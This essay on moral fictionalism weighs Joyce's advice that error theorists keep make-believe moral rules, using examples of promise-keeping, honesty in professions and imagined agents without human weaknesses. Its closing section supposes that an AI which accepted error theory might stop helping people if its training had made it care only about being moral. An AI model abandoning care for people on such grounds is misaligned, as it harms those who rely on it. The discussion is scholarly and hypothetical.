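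Gerritsen doubts that concern for others would fill many of the gaps in Gauthier's morality. She cites psychological research suggesting that when people help others purely for their sake, empathy normally motivates them, and empathy is selective. People feel more for relatives, friends, members of their own ethnic group and whoever is in front of them. A photograph of one drowned refugee can make newspaper readers want to help, while statistics about many similar victims leave them unmoved. Empathy is therefore weak in much the same cases that Gauthier's morality fails to cover. Disabled people are a partial exception, because most people may feel close enough to some disabled person to care. Gerritsen thinks that even this protection would be fragile, since it would last only as long as enough people went on caring.

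Some people help strangers without feeling much for them, because they think it is right. Gerritsen argues that a fictionalist can't count this motive when she chooses her rules, because she no longer has the belief behind it. Schwarz goes further and doubts that anyone can tell which motives depend on moral belief. He believes that other creatures have moral value. If he cares about them because of that belief, and fictionalists are right that it is false, his caring rests on a mistake and he can't use it to justify the fiction.

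He thinks this is especially awkward for fictionalists, because they hold both that moral judgements are genuine beliefs and that these beliefs motivate people. If moral beliefs didn't motivate anyone, people would lose nothing practical by giving them up. The simplest way to combine the two claims is to suppose that everyone has a fixed desire to bring about whatever is morally good. Such people would resemble a worshipper who wants above all to obey God. While he believes that God commands fasting on Fridays, he fasts and gets angry with people who don't. If he comes to believe that God requires eating pretzels on Fridays, he eats pretzels and gets angry with people who don't.

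Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Schwarz calls people like this moral fetishists, and he thinks most of us are different. When he watches a film about factory farming, he wants the farming to stop, but not because he wants the world to contain more of some special moral property. His beliefs and feelings are so entangled that he doesn't see how a fictionalist could divide his desires into those that rest on moral belief and those that don't.

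Perhaps an error theorist doesn't have to divide her desires in advance. She could give up her moral beliefs and see what she still wants. A man who stopped eating pork for religious reasons may still find it disgusting years after he loses his faith, and his disgust is as real as any other. Similarly, Nora may find that she still wants factory farming to stop. But she can't know beforehand how much of her concern will survive, so Joyce can't promise her that her rules will survive either.

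It is also uncertain whether every surviving desire should count. Gerritsen notes that Joyce, in arguing for error theory, ties a person's reasons to the advice she would give herself if she were fully informed and deliberated flawlessly. If a fully informed Nora would lose interest in farm animals, she might advise the actual Nora to drop the rules that protect them.

Suppose, however, that Nora's concern for animals does survive and that she approves of it. An abolitionist will say that she can protect them out of concern and doesn't need a duty. Joyce can answer that this kind of concern easily gives way in a supermarket, where she sees the cheap chicken but not the shed it came from. A fictional duty might help her act on a concern she really has, just as it might help her keep an inconvenient promise. This gives her a reason to keep some duties to animals and future people, although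 they would be only as demanding as her concern for them when she is calm.

### Whether the familiar rules do more good than harm

Gerritsen and Schwarz describe how a fictionalist might lose rules that most people are glad to have. Abolitionists worry more about the rules she would keep. Kalf separates two of their complaints. The first is that morality often requires people to do things that are bad for them, such as leaving a thriving business to fight for their country. The second is that moralising does harm whatever the rules are, because it adds unanswerable questions to disputes about what to do. A fictionalist can meet the first complaint by choosing better rules, which Gerritsen's argument supports, but she can't meet the second that way.

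Morris disputes Joyce's assumption that morality is beneficial on balance, citing research by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee. He says they found that people and countries that put more emphasis on morality tend to be more favourable to violence. He reports that eight of the ten countries with the lowest morality scores were less favourable to violence than average, and seven of the ten with the highest scores were more favourable.

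In *Nastiness, morality and religiosity in 33 nations*, Stankov and Lee (2016) gave 20 questionnaires about social attitudes to 6,938 people, most of them university students. The answers varied along three main dimensions, which they named Morality, Nastiness and Religiosity. When they analysed people from all the countries together, Morality and Nastiness did not correlate. This is hard to reconcile with Morris's claim that the link holds for individuals, unless he means a narrower measure of attitudes to violence.

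The comparison between countries is weak evidence too. Here Stankov and Lee found only one dimension, Conservatism. Students in South East Asia, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa scored high on Morality, Nastiness and Religiosity, and students in Europe and the English-speaking countries scored low on all three. These regions also differ in wealth, government and history, any of which could explain why the scores rise and fall together. The questionnaires also don't measure how often people hurt one another. Morris partly answers this by noting that the countries most favourable to violence correspond closely to the more violent ones on the 2012 Global Peace Index. But even a reliable difference between countries would not show what would happen if Nora took her own promises less seriously.

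Morris also blames morality for more than a billion deaths in war, because he thinks no large war could have happened without moral arguments. This is not enough to show that morality is to blame, since no large war could have happened without food either, and many people have opposed wars on moral grounds. His comparison of gun laws in New Zealand and the United States is more instructive. In *Moral Damages*, Morris (2024) recalls that after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, called for a ban on military-style semi-automatic weapons as a matter of national interest. Parliament passed it within a month, by 119 votes to 1. In the United States, opponents of similar laws appeal to individual rights and usually succeed in blocking them.

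Morris concludes that self-interest, empathy and reason can provide the benefits people expect from morality. However, New Zealand differs from the United States in many other ways, and he concedes in a note that Ardern's speech may have stirred moral feelings without using moral words. His substitutes also have the limits that Gerritsen describes. New Zealanders were grieving for people whom a gunman had killed in their country a few days earlier, but self-interest and empathy are much less likely to produce a law that protects people who will live two centuries from now.

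Joyce answers the charge that morality does harm by saying that he is advising a population of error theorists, who would keep only the parts of morality that produce good results. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that life would go on as before, because people who could drop every harmful rule could also drop the burdensome ones that protect animals and strangers. Morris objects instead that error theorists actually live among believers, so a fictionalist who plays along with the prevailing rules may reinforce beliefs that lead other people to do harm.

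### One fictionalist among believers

If Nora is the only error theorist in her town, she has more reason to keep the familiar rules than she would in a society of fictionalists. In a prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't matter to her whether her partners believe in morality or only make believe, so long as they cooperate with people who seem to share their rules. But believers will also think badly of her if they see her kick a dog or refuse to help a disabled colleague. Gerritsen expects that a society of fictionalists would gradually stop punishing such behaviour, and she accepts that her conclusions may not extend to a lone error theorist. Still, Nora has this extra reason only to keep rules that the people around her enforce. If they expect her to do little for future people, she has little reason to do more.

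A fictionalist's words are harder to fit into the fiction than her conduct. Believers will take her moral remarks as assertions, so a lone fictionalist can change only how she thinks, as Ingram points out. For example, she tells her neighbour that torture is evil while thinking that this is untrue.

Joyce's verdict on a fictionalist who uses moral language without mentioning her disbelief is "it's fine (probably)". If a friend suggests meeting at sunrise, nobody needs to point out that the sun doesn't really rise. Similarly, in a conversation about Nazi war crimes, it would be confusing and rude to explain that nothing is morally wrong. If the conversation turns to whether moral properties exist, the fictionalist can say what she thinks.

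Ingram is less relaxed, because people rely on one another's moral words when they plan things together. The friend who mentions the sunrise already knows that the earth turns, and would feel no differently about Nora if she said so. But he might trust her less if he discovered that she had never believed what she told him about loyalty. Ingram doesn't think error theorists are untrustworthy, and says they haven't been in his experience, but they may seem so. In the prisoner's dilemma, Nora would then be a holder whom her partners mistake for a non-holder, and she would get 0 even though she cooperated. Telling people her views would increase this risk, so she has a practical reason to keep them quiet.

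Ingram is particularly concerned about work in which people expect a high standard of honesty. Patients need truthful doctors to give informed consent. Clients expect a lawyer to be open with them when she draws up a contract or handles a divorce. Teachers are often responsible for children's moral education. He would like to know how people who aren't committed to error theory would react if they learned that their doctor or lawyer was going along with moral talk without believing it.

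A doctor could probably avoid most of the difficulty. If a patient asks whether she will tell him bad news, she can truthfully answer that she always does, because that is a statement about her conduct. She would have a problem only if he asked whether she thinks it wrong to hide bad news from patients. A teacher would find the difficulty harder to avoid. A pupil who asks whether stealing is really wrong may be asking in earnest, and the teacher's considered answer is no. If she says yes, she deceives a child whom her professional standards require her to teach honestly, but if she says no, she leaves the fiction and perhaps alarms the parents. Hearing such questions every week would also keep reminding her of error theory, so she couldn't rely much on distraction.

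Nora could set the fiction aside whenever the disadvantages of deceiving people outweighed the benefits. But Ingram observes that the more often she does this, the less distinctively fictionalist her policy becomes. It begins to resemble negotiationism, Björn Eriksson and Jonas Olson's 2019 proposal that error theorists be flexible about whether, when and how they take part in moral thought and talk. Eriksson and Olson attach this advice to conservationism, which they think is the best policy in certain ideal conditions. Ingram thinks the advice could also stand alone, as a recommendation to use or avoid moral language according to what best serves one's ends in the situation.

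This advice is sensible for speech but riskier for thought, because it could lead Nora to reconsider her rule on Friday evening. She could keep moral thinking as a fixed habit and adjust only her words. With a patient or a client she would describe what she does and leave out right and wrong, and with the neighbour she would say that she had promised. Joyce also separates his advice about thought from his advice about speech. But to choose her words this way, Nora would have to remember, at least at work, which of them she believes, and Joyce's fictionalist does best when she has forgotten this.

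## Whether agents without human weaknesses could use a moral fiction

Joyce's advice suits someone who gives in to temptation, can forget for a while what she believes, and grew up thinking in moral terms. Most people are like this, but a reasoning agent need not be. In his 2011 article, Joyce says we can imagine intelligent creatures who feel nothing about fictional characters. Such creatures could follow the plot of a novel and understand error theory, but a moral fiction would be no use to them.

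He doesn't treat this as an objection, since he offers fictionalism as good advice for "some of the people some of the time". According to Ingram, his 2024 book also notes that one could ask the now-what question of people with different temperaments, desires and cultures, and with stronger or weaker grounds for believing error theory. People already differ in self-control, upbringing and how much they brood. Imagining agents who entirely lack one of the usual human traits shows how much the case for the fiction depends on that trait.

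### Without weakness of will

Suppose Nora valued future benefits at a steady 10 per cent less for each day of waiting. She would then prefer keeping her promise over going to the beach throughout, and a make-believe obligation that added 12 to the value of keeping it would not change her choice.

It would do harm in a slightly different case. If the neighbour's help were worth 80 to her instead of 100, then on Saturday it would be worth about 47, against 50 for the beach, and she would have preferred the beach all along. The extra 12 would now lead her to carry boxes when, by her own settled standards, she would do better to go to the beach. Joyce says that a well-functioning fiction never prompts people to do anything they wouldn't choose on reflection, but someone with perfect self-control already does what she would choose on reflection.

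An agent without weakness of will still needs time to think. Suppose she makes a hundred promises a year and would spend twenty minutes deciding whether to keep each one, or about 33 hours in total. If breaking five of them saved her two hours each, she would get back only ten hours. She does better to keep them all without thinking. But a policy of keeping promises saves as much time as a moral rule. Joyce prefers moral rules because people under pressure find excuses to depart from their policies, which this agent doesn't do.

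Self-control doesn't solve every problem of commitment, though. Two selfish people who aren't weak-willed can still both defect in a prisoner's dilemma and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A Nora with perfect self-control could calmly keep the £500 she promised to send to her neighbour's cousin. She might even be harder to trust than the ordinary Nora, who sometimes acts against her own interests out of guilt.

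A moral fiction might therefore be useful to her if other people can tell who takes promises seriously and cooperate only with them. A plain policy of keeping promises would work as well if others could recognise it and she kept to it when nobody was watching. On Gauthier's view of rational plans, she would keep to it. If he is wrong, she will abandon the policy when she opens the envelope. She will abandon the fiction too if she remembers what it is for, so it has an advantage over the policy only if she can forget its purpose.

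### With every belief in view

Now suppose Nora is as easily tempted as before but is always aware of everything she believes. She can't use Joyce's method of distraction because, as Morris notes, it requires error theory to stay in the background of a person's mind.

She may be unable to make-believe moral claims. If having error theory constantly in mind counts as reminding herself of it, then by Jaquet and Naar's standard she is always in a critical context. She would then have no other context in which she assents to the claim that she must keep her promise, and so, by Joyce's definition, no moral make-belief.

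This may be too strict, because an actress can stay in character while knowing that she is making a film. Joyce's definition ties critical contexts to scrutiny and questioning, and a person can have a belief in mind without questioning anything. So Nora could perhaps play along with morality as people play along with the rules of a card game. That would be enough for most conversations. If she and her friends all say "you promised" to show that they are relying on each other, they will still understand one another while remembering error theory. But they could coordinate just as well by saying "I'm counting on you", which no error theorist has to disown. The moral phrase is more useful to her among believers, and Dockstader would let error theorists use it there.

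Playing along in this way is unlikely to help her much on Saturday, when the beach is worth 50 to her and keeping her promise is worth 40. She needs a precommitment that still works when she understands it. For example, she could give a friend something worth 15 to her and agree to forfeit it if she doesn't turn up at the neighbour's. The beach would then be worth only 35, so she would help him and get her deposit back. She would have to arrange this by Thursday, because from Friday she prefers the beach and would not want to commit herself to helping.

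The deposit works only if the friend can find out what she did, so it would be useless for the envelope, which nobody else knows about. A person who can lose herself in a moral fiction might post the envelope without thinking, but someone who always remembers why she has the fiction has nothing comparable to rely on, only non-moral motives such as pride or affection for the dead man.

### Without a moral upbringing

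Joyce describes childhood as "one grand advertising campaign" that gets people to take ideas of right and wrong seriously. He thinks natural selection has probably made us receptive to it, because moral thinking helped our ancestors have more children than their competitors. Suppose a woman called Ines was born without this receptiveness and missed the campaign. She gives in to temptation and gets absorbed in films like anybody else, but she has never felt guilty or thought that anyone deserved blame. At thirty she reads Joyce's book and decides to follow his advice.

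Another of Joyce's examples, Mary, who believed in astrology as a teenager and now thinks it is nonsense, suggests what might happen. Joyce uses her to show that a person can have good reasons to say that Sagittarians are optimistic without believing it, perhaps as a joke or to avoid insulting her hosts. Mary might still feel a slight thrill at a promising horoscope. A friend who never believed in astrology could say the same things for the same reasons, but she would have no thrill left over from earlier belief.

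Ines is in the friend's position. She could learn to apply "wrong" to the same acts as everybody else, and tell herself on Friday evening that she must keep her word. But she would have the thought without feeling the disgust, anger and guilt that Joyce expects an immersed fictionalist to feel.

Ines might develop some of these feelings with practice. Football supporters know that people invented the offside rule, and they still get furious when a referee misapplies it. If a game can do that, ten years of moral make-believe might produce something like guilt. But a supporter's fury depends on a real desire for his side to win. Ines could probably develop similar feelings about a plain policy of keeping promises if she cared about her friends and they complained whenever she let them down.

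Ines does have one advantage over former believers. None of her desires ever rested on moral belief, so she doesn't face Schwarz's problem of sorting out which ones do. She can ask what she wants, for herself and for others, and choose rules that help her get it.

She also has no old moral habits, so her choice is less constrained, which other people may regret. Humans might keep duties to animals or future people because a familiar morality is hard to change, but she doesn't have that reason. She will include these duties only if she already cares about animals and future people, and then it is unclear why she needs them.

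### Letting desires and plans carry the commitment

Joyce himself explains how people could manage without moral thinking. We can "simply decide to be kind to each other", he writes, and to refrain from harm and repay our debts. He points out that men don't queue at sperm banks to have as many children as possible, although natural selection might seem to favour it. People can likewise decide to support cooperation for their own reasons, whatever moral thinking evolved to do. His main reservation, that moral thinking suits human psychology, doesn't apply to Ines.

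An agent could maintain a commitment without a fiction by replacing moral belief with disapproval, as Svoboda (2015) recommends in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*. Even if Nora always kept error theory in mind, she could disapprove of letting the neighbour down, since disapproving does not involve any claim that the theory denies.

Joyce's point that a person most needs a rule when she cares least applies to disapproval too. But an agent whose concerns don't weaken from one day to the next doesn't need a rule to make up for them. Svoboda rests morality's usefulness on contingent facts. He argues that moral motivation and cooperation serve desires that many people have, perhaps because of stable features of human psychology. His argument doesn't show that morality would be useful to agents who lack these features.

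An agent can also commit itself through agreements. In Lenman's story, a society rejects morality, rebuilds its rules, and introduces a word for whatever the agreed rules require. Claims that use this word can be plainly true, so an agent that remembers everything can make them without pretence. It would then need only to want the agreement to last and to be steady enough to do its share.

Both methods fail for an agent with no concern for others and nothing to gain from them. Lenman discusses Joyce's example of an unrepentant killer, whom Lenman calls Felon. Felon wanted to kill his victim, the killing frustrated none of his desires, and he even wanted to be caught and punished. His desires include no commitment to leave people alone, and a moral fiction couldn't supply one, because he would choose a fiction for how well it served those same desires. Moral criticism would probably not move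 him either, and Lenman admits that urging Felon to change might be useless.

A selfish agent who wants a long and comfortable life is easier to live with, because he needs other people's cooperation. If he is weak-willed, a moral fiction might help him keep promises that benefit him in the long run. But if he has perfect self-control and never forgets anything, he needs only a policy of keeping promises whenever breaking them might harm him. That policy doesn't protect other people when he is certain nobody will find out.

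Other people can protect themselves without persuading such agents of anything. Lenman quotes the philosopher Sharon Street on an imaginary Caligula whose cruel desires are perfectly coherent. She thinks he has no reason to change, but that people who care about morality have every reason to lock him up and defend themselves against him. Joyce similarly argues that a society without morality could restrain people with no interest in cooperation, just as a moral one does.

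Schwarz's moral fetishists are more worrying in one respect, because they may behave well for years. If such an agent has no other concern for anyone and comes to accept error theory, it will lose its only reason to help people. A fiction wouldn't restore that reason, because the agent wants to do what is really good. A worshipper who wants to obey God would likewise not be satisfied by pretending to obey him. Humans who lose their moral beliefs usually still have affection, habit and fear of disgrace to motivate them. An agent might have none of these, so caring directly about people is a safer basis for its good behaviour than wanting to be moral.

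### Artificial agents

No known work directly addresses whether an artificial agent could act on moral commitments that it regards as untrue. The closest is *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which raises the possibility that training an AI to serve human interests and values could distort its philosophical reasoning. According to the post, the AI might plausibly adopt a strong form of moral anti-realism, because that position seems to fit best with being sure that serving people is right, or at least not wrong. Such an AI would not have to be an error theorist, since many anti-realists think moral judgements are not systematically mistaken.

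Two other works address different questions. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) discusses the objection that language models only imitate ethics, like an actor who portrays virtue without having it. The objectors think the models lack understanding, consciousness or intent, whereas Joyce's fictionalist has all of these and lacks only belief. *Black Box Deployed* answers that, for responsible deployment, it matters more whether a system's conduct is consistently acceptable than whether the system is a moral agent. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, proposes that people treat AI agents as morally accountable within a fiction, and that developers make this clear to users. Only the people need to take up this fiction, and the AI need not have any attitude to morality.

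It isn't obvious which of the imagined agents an AI would resemble. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of moral talk, so it is not in quite the same position as Ines. But learning from moral talk need not produce moral feelings. If an AI came to accept error theory, its conduct might depend on whether its training had led it to care about people or only to do whatever it believed was morally right.
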